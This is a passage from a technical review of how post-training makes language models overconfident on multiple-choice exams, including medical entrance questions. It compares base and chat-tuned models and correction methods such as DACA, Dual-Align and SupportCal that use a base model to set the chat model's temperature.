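In November 2023, some of the same researchers tried to raise the released GPT-4's accuracy with better prompts (Nori, Lee and colleagues, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*). For each test question, they put the five most similar solved questions in the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 had written for each. They then ran the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and took the most frequent answer.

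This raised accuracy on four-option MedQA to 90.2%, above the 86.10% that the base model had reached with the simple prompt. The released model evidently had medical knowledge that the simple prompt had not brought out, though the comparison is uneven because the base model did not get the same help. The researchers report no new calibration measurements. They cite their earlier finding that GPT-4 was "well-calibrated" on multiple-choice questions, but that description is broad, since the only published figures for that result come from one confidence range.

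*The Power of Prompting* (2023), Microsoft Research's blog post about the new prompts, includes the base model in a chart of MedQA scores, but this chart also shows only accuracy. In the post, the released model scores 81.7% without examples and 83.9% with random ones, between 2.5 and 3 points higher than in March. The post does not explain the increase. OpenAI may have updated the model, or the researchers may have changed the prompt. If the later score is the better measure, the base model's lead with examples shrinks from 4.7 points to 2.2.

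No one seems to have published a calibration curve for GPT-4's base model on medical questions since then. OpenAI has not released the model's weights, and the later medical comparisons use open-weight models.

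## Open-weight model pairs on general questions: which training step raises confidence

Developers of some open-weight models publish the weights from intermediate training stages as well as the base and chat-tuned models, so researchers can measure calibration after pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training. Studies of these models consistently show that chat tuning usually makes them overconfident on general multiple-choice questions, but the results differ on which stage contributes most to the overconfidence.

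### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining tends to calibrate a model because overconfidence raises its log loss. When Kalai and colleagues rescale the model's more probable responses by a factor $s$, the loss changes in this way:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} - p(\mathcal{A})\log s + \log\bigl(s\,\hat p(\mathcal{A}) + 1 - \hat p(\mathcal{A})\bigr)$$

Suppose the model assigns these responses 80% of its probability, $\hat p(\mathcal{A})$, but they make up only 70% of the real text, $p(\mathcal{A})$. The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is then 0.10, so reducing $s$ lowers the loss until it reaches its minimum at $s \approx 0.58$, where the model assigns them exactly 70%. Similarly, for temperature, if dividing all the scores by one number lowered the loss on the training text, further training could make that correction.

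The argument requires a flexible enough network and training that has reached a point where no small change lowers the loss. When Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to prompts, they use a single $s$ for all of them, so the result holds only on average over prompts. A model could be overconfident about law and underconfident about history and still meet the condition. If the network could rescale its answers on law separately, the argument would apply to law alone. But a subject that is rare in the training text adds little to the total loss, so training only weakly corrects miscalibration on that subject.

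A model can also be calibrated when its accuracy is low. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. All eight scored only slightly above chance on MMLU, yet ECE fell steadily with size, as the larger models' confidence settled into a lower and narrower range. During training, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's calibration improved while its accuracy barely rose, until ECE went up again at the final checkpoint. The trend with size was less consistent in the original LLaMA models.

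### The answer and its format

A base model given a bare exam question may continue with something other than an answer letter. He, Cui and colleagues (2023) found in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* that this affects measured confidence. They compared Llama and Llama-2 base models (7 to 70 billion parameters) with the chat-tuned Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat on seven tasks, including MMLU, commonsense and logic questions, and judging whether film reviews were positive.

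As a model's confidence they took the probability of its chosen letter among all possible tokens, without rescaling the letters to sum to 1. This number combines two kinds of uncertainty:

$$p(\text{response}) = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{format}) \times p(\text{format})$$

For example, a base model might have a 40% chance of replying with a letter, and choose B 70% of the time when it does. Its measured confidence in B would then be 0.28. If such answers are right 70% of the time, the model looks badly underconfident, though its rescaled option probability of 0.70 would match its accuracy exactly.

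The base models behaved much like this when the prompt had no solved examples. Adding five examples raised the probability of a letter and produced well-calibrated confidence. Ending the prompt with an opening bracket, as Nori and colleagues did, removed much of the difference between prompts with and without examples.

The chat-tuned models readily replied with letters but were overconfident with or without examples. Averaged over the tasks, each had a higher ECE than its base model. The accuracy difference within pairs shrank or reversed as the models got larger, but the calibration gap remained substantial. On some individual tasks without examples, the base model was so underconfident that the chat-tuned model had the lower ECE.

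He et al. also rewrote the MMLU questions as conversations, the format chat-tuned models normally receive. In this format, solved examples improved the chat-tuned models' calibration, but only to about the level they had reached with the plain prompt. An unfamiliar prompt format therefore can't explain most of the calibration gap in these models.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning usually minimises the same log loss as pretraining, but on a much smaller set of responses. If the developer trains on this set several times, the network can lower the loss by giving responses it has already seen a probability close to 1. That much confidence may be too high for new exam questions.

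Zhu and colleagues tested the effect by tuning the base model LLaMA-7B on two datasets, cut to the same size for comparison. Alpaca contains 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks. OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers, from which the researchers took 11,000 English exchanges. They measured calibration after each of three passes through the training data, using MMLU questions preceded by five solved examples.

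Tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. After one pass over OpenAssistant, the model was slightly better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, perhaps because it followed instructions better. Further passes quickly made its calibration worse. Accuracy stayed fairly stable throughout, so a loss of knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause. The same general pattern appeared when the models predicted ordinary text and named entities from Wikipedia.

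The researchers suggest that the human-written OpenAssistant data did less harm than Alpaca because it was more varied. When they mapped the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed tight clusters and OpenAssistant's were more spread out. But the datasets also differ in style and in who wrote them, so the comparison does not show that variety was the cause.

The training method also affected calibration. When the researchers repeated the tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, calibration worsened very little from one pass to the next, often by about 0.001 in ECE. This fits the idea that calibration worsens when a model fits a small dataset too closely, since LoRA limits how far the model can move from its pretrained state.

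### Preference training

RLHF often uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to raise the chat model's scores from the reward model, a learned model of human preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the chat model on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute overconfidence to "preference collapse". For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the tuned model $\pi$ tends to favour $y_w$ more strongly than people do:

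$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)} > P(y_w \succ y_l)$$

If 70% of people prefer the first of two responses, a preference-trained model might give that response 95% of the probability it splits between them. Xiao and colleagues argue that this exaggeration carries over to exam questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. The preference-trained models they tested had ECEs of 14.2% to 20.1%.

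Ordinary evaluation does little to discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark each answer only as right or wrong. A correct letter scores the same whether the model gives it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so a developer who tunes for benchmark scores has no reason to notice the difference.

Reward models may also favour confident wording directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence figure on a ten-point scale to responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. Given two copies of the same response, one with a figure of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3, the models tested consistently preferred the more confident copy, whether the response was good or bad. When the better of two different responses had the low figure and the worse one had the high figure, the models chose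 the worse response much more often than they did without the figures.

The researchers then retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. With Llama-3-8B, PPO using the new reward model lowered ECE by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with standard PPO on a set of school mathematics problems. The new reward model also did better than the old one when both PPO versions used the same confidence prompts, which is good evidence that the reward itself contributes to overconfidence.

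All of this concerns stated confidence. When a reward model's input is only the letter B, its score is the same whether the chat model gave B a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. Higher rewards for confident wording therefore do not by themselves explain sharper option probabilities. Preference collapse explains them more directly.

### Which stage does more harm

Zhu et al. then trained their Alpaca-tuned model with PPO and found no significant further rise in ECE, even after three passes. He et al. tested two other training sequences at each stage and got different results.

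| Base model | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Effect of instruction tuning | Further effect of preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Alpaca | PPO with LoRA, responses ranked by GPT-4 | ECE rises | No significant rise in ECE |
| LLaMA-7B | AlpacaFarm | PPO, human preferences | Confidence rises | Confidence rises again |
| Mistral 7B | UltraChat conversations | DPO | Confidence flat, calibration preserved | Confidence rises sharply |

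The first two rows start from the same base model, and differences in method could explain why their results seem to conflict. One study reports ECE and the other confidence, which can rise without increasing ECE if accuracy rises with it. The prompts also differed, since Zhu and colleagues used five solved examples and He and colleagues used none. Most importantly, Zhu and colleagues ran PPO with LoRA, which had already limited the damage to calibration in their instruction-tuning experiments. Their result may show that gentle preference training does little further harm to a model that is already overconfident, but it doesn't show that preference training is harmless in general.

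The Mistral result is the strongest evidence against blaming instruction tuning alone. However, it comes from only one model sequence, and both the base model and the tuning data differ from those in the other rows. Either difference could explain why instruction tuning left Mistral's calibration intact.

A small experiment by He and colleagues suggests that what a training stage teaches matters more than whether it is called instruction tuning or DPO. They trained LLaMA-7B on an artificial multiple-choice task in which the model picks the option that matches a given English word. The model started at 70.3% accuracy and received 500 training steps with one example each. Some versions trained only the response format, for instance by rewarding "(A)" over "It's (A)". Others trained the choice of letter, alone or together with the format. The researchers ran each version with instruction tuning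 and with DPO, and tested the resulting models on MMLU.

Training the model only on answer format left its calibration on MMLU close to the base model's when prompted with solved examples. Training it on which letter to choose made it overconfident with either method, and DPO had the worst effect. So a few hundred easy questions containing no relevant subject knowledge were enough to raise confidence on a difficult exam. DPO on format alone raised accuracy on the artificial task to 95.8% without harming calibration on MMLU.

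The log-loss argument is a plausible explanation. On a task the model can master completely, it minimizes loss by putting full confidence in the correct letter each time, and it appears to carry this confidence over to questions it cannot answer reliably. Training on hard questions should then have the opposite effect, and Xiao and colleagues' remedy works roughly that way. They further tuned preference-trained models on exam questions from a particular field, using the standard log loss on the correct letter and, in some versions, a penalty for the difference between confidence and accuracy. ECE fell from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%.

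This remedy is limited by a threshold, which Xiao and colleagues define as the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. They argue that tuning can restore calibration below the threshold without reducing accuracy, and that preference-trained models usually start there. If tuning pushes accuracy above the threshold, some calibration error is unavoidable by definition. In practice, the threshold is unknown for a real model, and heavy tuning for a higher exam score can overshoot it.

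The most recent results don't settle which stage causes more overconfidence. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to preference training and report it with several methods. In a 2026 test of Qwen2.5-7B after PPO, DPO and GRPO (a newer reinforcement-learning method), a correction reduced ECE in every case. Both results show that preference-trained models tend to be overconfident, which nobody in this debate disputes. To measure how much each stage contributes, researchers would have to vary one stage at a time while keeping the base model and training method the same.

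### What changes inside the network

The Qwen test comes from *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also examines how the two models in a pair reach their answers. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into token scores. The researchers applied this conversion to every layer's output, a technique called the logit lens, to get provisional probabilities for the answer options at each layer.

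They compared Llama-3.1-8B with its chat-tuned version on MMLU using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and, in the form used here, 1 when they do not overlap.

Where both models chose the same answer, their provisional probabilities stayed close through the layers, but the chat-tuned model ended with higher confidence. Luo and colleagues call this confidence drift. Both models have the same accuracy on these questions because they give the same answers, so higher accuracy can't justify the increase. For example, if 750 of 1,000 shared answers are correct, an average confidence of 0.75 matches the accuracy, and 0.90 is 15 points too high. The base model may have been slightly underconfident on these questions, though, because agreement between two models is a sign that a question is easy.

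Where the models chose different answers, the divergence was negligible in the early layers, then jumped at a particular middle layer. The researchers call this "process drift". Some divergence is inevitable, because two models that pick different letters must have different final probabilities. But the abrupt jump suggests that post-training changed how the model arrives at some answers, as well as how strongly it favours them.

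It is harder to accept, as it stands, Luo and colleagues' further claim that the chat-tuned Qwen2.5-14B settles on an answer early and then holds to it rigidly. They calculated how the model's score for its chosen letter was distributed over the layers after the split, and summarised that distribution as an entropy, which is low when a few layers dominate. Very high confidence went with low entropy after chat tuning but not before. By their formula, though, a score that stayed level through the layers would give the highest possible entropy. Low entropy means that the score is much larger in some layers than in others, which could simply be another effect of sharper scores.

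### How far one temperature corrects the problem

Luo and colleagues used their diagnosis to build Dual-Align, a correction that needs the base model but no answer key. It chooses a temperature for the chat-tuned model by comparing the two models' final probabilities where their processing is similar, and the entropies described above where it diverges. An earlier method compared the two models' confidence only on questions where they agreed. The table gives the chat-tuned models' ECE on MMLU, in percentage points.

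| Chat-tuned model | Uncorrected | Earlier method | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8 | 16.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

A single temperature can remove most of the error in all three models (last column). Much of the change from post-training is therefore a uniform sharpening of the scores, as Kadavath and colleagues found for Anthropic's models. Gemma's change was less uniform, since an error of about 5 points remains after fitting the temperature. Dual-Align also corrects only the final confidence. A temperature cannot undo process drift because it leaves the model's answers and its path to them unchanged. Luo and colleagues also report improvements on medical entrance-exam questions.

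The best temperature varies with the task. He and colleagues estimated the best temperature for Llama-2-Chat 70B by matching its probabilities to those of its base model. They got 1.25 for a set of elementary science questions, 2.27 for MMLU and 3.62 for detecting toxic comments. Anthropic's fixed value of 2.5 still worked fairly well overall.

Within MMLU, a fixed temperature helped some subjects and hurt others. Before correction, Llama-2-Chat 70B's ECE ranged from 5 points in high-school government and politics to 37 in moral scenarios, and averaged about 17 over the 57 subjects. It was 31 in Professional Law, 20 in Professional Accounting and 15 in Professional Medicine. A temperature of 2.5 cut the error in Professional Law to 8 points but raised it in jurisprudence from 7 to 24, presumably by making the model underconfident there. These figures cover only the chat-tuned model, so the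 high error in law does not yet show a larger calibration gap between the base and chat-tuned models.

### Calibration and ranking

A chat-tuned model can lose its calibration and still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. For example, if a base model gives the four options on one question scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, its confidence in the top answer is 0.81. On another question, scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.71. If tuning doubles all the scores, the confidences rise to 0.98 and 0.95. Both may now be far too high, but the first is still higher, so a user can decide which answers to check first almost as well as before.

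In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave 14 chat-tuned models up to 6,000 questions from each of five multiple-choice sets, including MMLU, using two versions of the prompt. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. Calibration error had no detectable relation to accuracy (the correlation was −0.21, which could easily be chance with so few models). But AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, rose strongly with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83).

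| Chat-tuned model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.57 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.86 |

SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost equally accurate, but GPT-3.5's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. Accuracy can't fully explain this gap, and differences in post-training may contribute to it.

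Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about its own uncertainty without erasing it. Their results give good evidence that the more accurate models keep this information. But they tested no base models, so they can't show how much ranking ability models lose in tuning, and they rely on Kadavath and colleagues' earlier test for the loss of calibration. Leng and colleagues compared models before and after PPO and found that standard PPO worsened both ranking and calibration, though again only for stated confidence.

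An overconfident model's confidence can still be useful in practice. Plaut and colleagues also let the models decline to answer, with one point for a right answer, none for declining and a penalty of one or two points for a wrong answer. A well-calibrated model should answer when its confidence is above 1/2 under the smaller penalty and above 2/3 under the larger. Those thresholds are too low for an overconfident model, so the researchers chose new ones using 20 questions with known answers. With the new thresholds, the models scored substantially higher than when they answered every question.

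## Open-weight model pairs on medical entrance-exam questions, 2025 and 2026

Three studies have tested chat-tuned open-weight models on MedMCQA, the Indian medical entrance questions, and used their base models to correct them. A typical question, which Xiao and colleagues print in full, asks which of four things hardly provokes antibodies: a polysaccharide, a protein, an antigen or an effector. (The key says a polysaccharide.)

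*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), the earlier correction method that did worse than Dual-Align on MMLU. Luo and colleagues also tested Dual-Align on MedMCQA in January 2026. A separate group, whose first author is a different Luo, published SupportCal in September 2026. The papers are easiest to tell apart by method name.

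All three papers focus mainly on correcting overconfidence. They report the chat-tuned models' errors in detail but give few figures for the base models, so the calibration gap can be calculated for only a few pairs.

### How the studies measure confidence

The DACA and Dual-Align prompts contain a question with four lettered options and an instruction to reply with the letter only, but no solved examples. All three studies use option probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, and calculate ECE over ten bins. The rescaling prevents the base models from showing the false underconfidence that He and colleagues found in prompts without solved examples.

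Each study sets aside 30% of the questions to choose a temperature, measures calibration on the other 70%, and repeats this with three or five random splits. Dual-Align uses the MedMCQA development set, which leaves about 2,900 questions for measurement. With that many questions, chance adds only a point or two to the ECE.

### Errors before correction

The SupportCal paper tests the widest selection of models, with 12 chat-tuned models from six families. Their uncorrected ECE averages 31.9 points and ranges from 20.6 for Qwen2.5-32B to 50.4 for Gemma3-4B. In the three families with several sizes, the larger models have lower ECE.

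| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 50.4 (4B) | 38.0 (12B) | 30.1 (27B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 32.4 (7B) | 27.3 (14B) | 20.6 (32B) |
| Yi-1.5 | 38.3 (6B) | 33.7 (9B) | 24.9 (34B) |

The other three models are Llama-3-8B (23.1), Qwen3-8B (27.1) and Mistral-7B (37.2). Llama and Mistral are almost the same size but differ by 14 points, so size only partly explains the differences between models.

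If Gemma3-4B was overconfident in every bin, its ECE of 50 points also means that it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly while assigning near-certain confidence to most of its answers. A larger model with the same confidence but more correct answers will have a lower ECE, so the lower ECE of larger models doesn't show that they are less confident.

The error remains large in much bigger models. The DACA paper reports 21.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 19.8 for Llama-3-70B, 20.5 for DeepSeek-V3 and 21.2 for GPT-4o. GPT-4's error on US licensing questions was much smaller, at 3 points, but that figure covers only its top confidence bin. MedMCQA is also harder (GPT-4 answered 72% of its questions correctly, against 87% of the official US ones), so a very confident model can be overconfident by a wider margin.

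### The calibration gap

The DACA paper reports MedMCQA calibration errors of 9.45 points for the base version of Llama-3-8B, 6.99 for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.42 for Gemma-3-12B. It also tests three chat-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B that other groups made with different methods. The paper provides both the base and chat-tuned errors needed to calculate the change for those three versions, but the errors for the developers' own chat-tuned models have to come from SupportCal.

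| Base model | Base ECE | Chat-tuned version | Chat-tuned ECE | Calibration gap | Same study? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.45 | Instruction tuning | 16.2 | 6.8 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.45 | Self-Instruct data | 17.0 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.45 | Repeated rounds of DPO | 23.3 | 13.9 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.45 | Developer's own | 23.1 | 13.7 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.99 | Developer's own | 32.4 | 25.4 | No |
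| Gemma-3-12B | 4.42 | Developer's own | 38.0 | 33.5 | No |

All six gaps are positive, and the first three are the most reliable. Those three come from versions of the same base model, tested on the same questions with the same prompt, but the DPO version has about twice the gap of the other two. The size of the medical calibration gap therefore depends heavily on which post-training a model received.

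The DACA paper labels the first version as instruction tuned, but it lists only a version that was also trained with IPO, a preference-training method, so the 6.8 points may include some effect of preference training. The paper also prints 6.990, with a margin of 0.102, both for the Qwen2.5-7B base model and for DeepSeek-V3 after correction, and one of the two may be a copying error.

Gaps that combine two studies are less precise, because the same chat-tuned model's results can differ by several points between papers. With an error of 8 points in either direction, the Qwen gap would still be at least 17 points and the Gemma gap at least 25. The Llama gap would be less certain, though it is close to the DPO version's gap, which comes from the DACA paper alone.

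For the remaining pairs, the SupportCal paper shows reliability diagrams of representative cases, in which the base models are generally better calibrated than their chat-tuned versions. The lowest calibration error among its 12 chat-tuned models is 20.6, more than twice the highest error among DACA's three base models. If all 12 base models were as poorly calibrated as Llama-3-8B, the average gap between base and chat-tuned errors would still be about 22 points.

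None of the three papers reports separate results for MedQA, PubMedQA or the official US licensing material, so this evidence for a large gap on medical questions comes from one collection of Indian exam questions.

### Training stages on medical questions

The DACA paper also follows one model, Tulu 3, through post-training. Tulu 3 is a chat-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B from Ai2, a US research institute that publishes the model's weights after each stage. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for correct answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation.

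| Stage of Tulu 3 | Uncorrected ECE on MedMCQA | Brier score, uncorrected | Brier score after DACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 14.9 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| Then DPO | 25.1 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| Then verifiable rewards | 25.2 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO added about 10 points to the ECE, and the last stage added nothing measurable. He and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral models tested on general questions, where DPO caused most of the loss of calibration. Instruction tuning may also have made calibration worse, because the paper gives no figure for the Llama-3.1-8B base model, and the ECE of 14.9 after instruction tuning may already be well above the base model's.

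Brier scores reflect accuracy and ranking as well as calibration. After temperature scaling corrects the confidence, the three stages have almost identical Brier scores. DPO therefore seems to have made the probabilities more extreme without much changing which answers were right or how the model ranked them.

Meta's chat-tuned Llama-3.1-8B has an uncorrected error of 16.9 points in the Dual-Align paper, about 8 points lower than the finished Tulu model. The protocols differ, but this again suggests that the post-training recipe matters a good deal.

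### How far the protocol changes the result

All three studies test the chat-tuned Gemma-3-27B on MedMCQA. Its uncorrected ECE is 28.9 in the DACA paper, 30.1 in SupportCal and 37.1 in Dual-Align. Results vary by little more than a point across repeated splits in each study, so chance can't explain the Dual-Align figure. Qwen2.5-14B, however, scores almost the same in Dual-Align (26.9) and SupportCal (27.3). Whatever differs between the protocols affects Gemma much more than Qwen.

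The wording of the prompt is one possible explanation. When the Dual-Align researchers tested the chat-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU with four phrasings of the instruction "respond with the letter only", its ECE ranged from 10.2 to 13.3 points. Another model may be more sensitive to wording.

None of the three papers reports whether the chat-tuned models received the questions inside a chat template, the markers that normally frame a conversation. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (Rasmussen and Qin, 2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense that these templates worsen calibration independently of post-training.

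Rasmussen and Qin's own experiment shows that a change in protocol can even reverse the sign of the gap. They had Mistral-7B and its chat-tuned version label 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions, which is a medical task but not an exam. Both models received the same plain prompts with five solved examples, without the chat-tuned model's usual chat format.

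Each label is a whole word of three to five tokens. Its score can be the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities or their average, which keeps long labels from being at a disadvantage. A softmax over the five scores then gives the probabilities. The table shows ECE in points at the models' normal numerical precision, with the gap calculated from the published figures.

| Scoring rule | Prompt | Base model | Chat-tuned model | Calibration gap |
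|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Structured | 15.9 | 27.0 | +11.1 |
| Sum | Plain | 6.3 | 21.1 | +14.8 |
| Average | Structured | 5.5 | 4.1 | −1.4 |
| Average | Plain | 18.3 | 15.7 | −2.6 |

Chat tuning appears to harm calibration seriously with the sum and not at all with the average. The signs of the gaps are the same when the researchers compress the models to eight or four bits per weight. They calculated no margins of error for ECE, so the smaller negative gaps could be chance.

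This is probably because averaging acts much like a temperature. Dividing a label's total log-probability by its token count (three to five) flattens the probabilities about as much as a temperature between 3 and 5 would. This improves the calibration of the overconfident chat-tuned model, but it can make the base model, which was less sharp to begin with, underconfident. The sum measures the model's predictions better than the average, a common rule of thumb, because only the sum gives the relative probabilities of the five complete labels.

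The two rules give the same result for a single-token answer such as B, so this problem does not affect the letter-based MedMCQA figures. It could affect any study that scores the full text of an answer. Rasmussen and Qin also call their results exploratory, partly because the automated search that chose the two prompts had used test sentences.

### Using the base model as a guide

Ordinary temperature scaling needs questions with known answers, which in medicine take expert time to write and check. DACA, Dual-Align and SupportCal don't need them because they use the base model's confidence as the target. DACA, the simplest of the three, adjusts the temperature to bring the chat-tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's.

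DACA and SupportCal measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Both methods fit a version of this formula:

$$\hat\tau = \arg\min_{\tau>0} \frac{\sum_n w_n\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_n \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(z_n/\tau)\bigr)}{\sum_n w_n}$$

The base model gives question $n$ a set of option probabilities $p_n$, the chat-tuned model gives it a set of scores $z_n$, and the question has weight $w_n$. The methods differ in how much weight they give questions on which the two models choose different letters. Such questions are common, with a median disagreement rate of 28.9% on MedMCQA in SupportCal's tests.

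The method works as intended when the models agree. Suppose both choose B, the base model with a probability of 0.70 and the chat-tuned model with 0.97, and each splits the remainder equally among the other letters. A temperature of 2.35 lowers the 0.97 to 0.70. Since the two models are right equally often when they give the same answer, a confidence that is well calibrated for the base model is also well calibrated for the chat-tuned model on these questions.

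Now suppose that the base model prefers A, with 0.60 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.10 each for C and D, while the chat-tuned model still gives B 0.97. Changing the temperature can't move another option ahead of B, so B's probability can't fall below 0.25. The chat-tuned model comes closest to the base model at infinite temperature, where every option gets 0.25.

That target is also wrong, because the base model's 0.60 is its confidence in A and doesn't directly measure how often the chat-tuned model is right when it chooses B. The base model's 0.20 for B is probably too low as well, because post-training usually improves accuracy, and a better model's choice of B is some evidence for B.

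The same temperature applies to every question, so the disagreements affect the model's confidence on all of them. If 28.9% of questions look like the second example and the rest like the first, the best temperature with equal weights is about 3.5, and the chat-tuned model's confidence falls to 0.56 on every question. If its answers are right 70% of the time when the models agree and 45% when they don't, its overall accuracy is 63%, so the correction makes it underconfident by 7 points. The DACA paper found the same kind of underconfidence in practice when it fitted the chat-tuned Yi-1.5-9B to its base model on two MMLU subjects.

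DACA gives disagreements a weight of zero. In the made-up case, this brings the temperature back to 2.35 and the confidence to 0.70. But the model's answers to all the questions include those on which it disagrees with the base model, and it is less accurate on those. Across all the questions, it is now overconfident by 7 points instead. A weight of about 0.4 for the disagreements would make its average confidence match its accuracy.

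SupportCal found much the same in practice. It added disagreements back into the fit a few at a time, each with full weight, and averaged the results over its models. ECE fell at first, was lowest with between 40% and 60% of the disagreements restored, and then rose. Because disagreements tend to raise the temperature, the early improvement suggests that DACA's temperatures were, on average, slightly too low.

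### When the best temperature is infinite

The DACA paper states that a question's best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the chat-tuned model's answer letter a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options. This is true in the example above, where the chat-tuned model scores the other three letters equally, but not in general.

The SupportCal paper gives the exact condition for the best temperature to be finite. The average of the chat-tuned model's scores, weighted by the base model's probabilities, must be higher than their plain average over the options. Suppose the chat-tuned model gives four options scores of 4, 3, 0 and 0, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.05. The base model gives the chat-tuned model's first choice a probability below 1/4, so DACA's rule predicts an infinite temperature. But the weighted average is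 2.9 and the plain average is 1.75, so the best temperature is finite, at about 2.5.

The difference matters because some disagreements are close calls, in which the chat-tuned model's second choice is the base model's first. These questions still carry useful information about how sharp the probabilities should be, but DACA discards them along with the disagreements that would push the temperature towards infinity.

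SupportCal keeps every disagreement but gives it a weight between 0 and 1, in two steps:

1. It divides the base model's probability for the chat-tuned model's letter by its probability for its own favourite. In the earlier example, this is 0.20 / 0.60, or one third.
2. It calculates the same ratio for two or four other base models of similar size, averages the results, and multiplies that average by the first ratio. If the others average 0.6, the final weight is 0.2.

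The second step helps distinguish between two possible causes of a high first ratio. The base model may divide its probability mainly between two letters, or it may spread it over all four with little basis for choosing among them. Support from other base models makes the first explanation more likely. In one test on the chat-tuned Yi-1.5-9B, the first ratio alone gave an ECE of 3.8, worse than DACA's 2.7, and adding the other models lowered it to 2.3. The researchers selected this case to illustrate the benefit, so it doesn't show how often the extra models are necessary.

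The method picks the combination of extra models that gives the chat-tuned model's answer letters the most support on average. It uses no answer key, so it can't separate justified support from a mistake that many base models share.

### What the correction achieves

On SupportCal's 12 models, DACA lowers the mean ECE from 31.9 to 6.7 points. SupportCal lowers it to 5.1 with either two or four extra base models.

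| Chat-tuned model | Uncorrected | DACA | SupportCal, two extra models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 33.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 50.4 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 24.9 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 38.3 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| Mean of all 12 | 31.9 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

SupportCal has a lower ECE than DACA on all 12 models, but usually by a small margin, and Gemma3-4B accounts for a third of the total improvement. Two of the Yi models have an ECE of more than 10 points with either method. A simpler method, which asks each question several times with the options in a different order and combines the probabilities, works better for the larger of these two, lowering its ECE to 4.6. However, that method leaves an average ECE of 18.0 across the 12 models.

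With SupportCal, using one temperature per model removes five sixths of the average error, so sharpening is mostly uniform on medical questions, as it is on general ones.

The Dual-Align researchers compared their method with DACA on three models.

| Chat-tuned model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37.1 | 26.9 | 12.9 |

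Dual-Align and SupportCal report very different results for DACA on Gemma-3-27B. DACA reduces the error from 37.1 to 26.9 points in Dual-Align, and from 30.1 to 3.9 in SupportCal. The different starting points explain little of this gap. In the Dual-Align test, a temperature fitted with the answer key left an error of 6.9 points, so a much better temperature existed and DACA failed to find it. Until someone runs both protocols side by side, Dual-Align's large advantage on Gemma is weak evidence that it is the better method.

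A chat-tuned model can also be paired with a different model's base model. GPT-4o's base model is not public, so the DACA researchers used three small open-weight base models instead.

| Guide | Guide's own ECE | GPT-4o after correction | DeepSeek-V3 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.2 | 20.5 |
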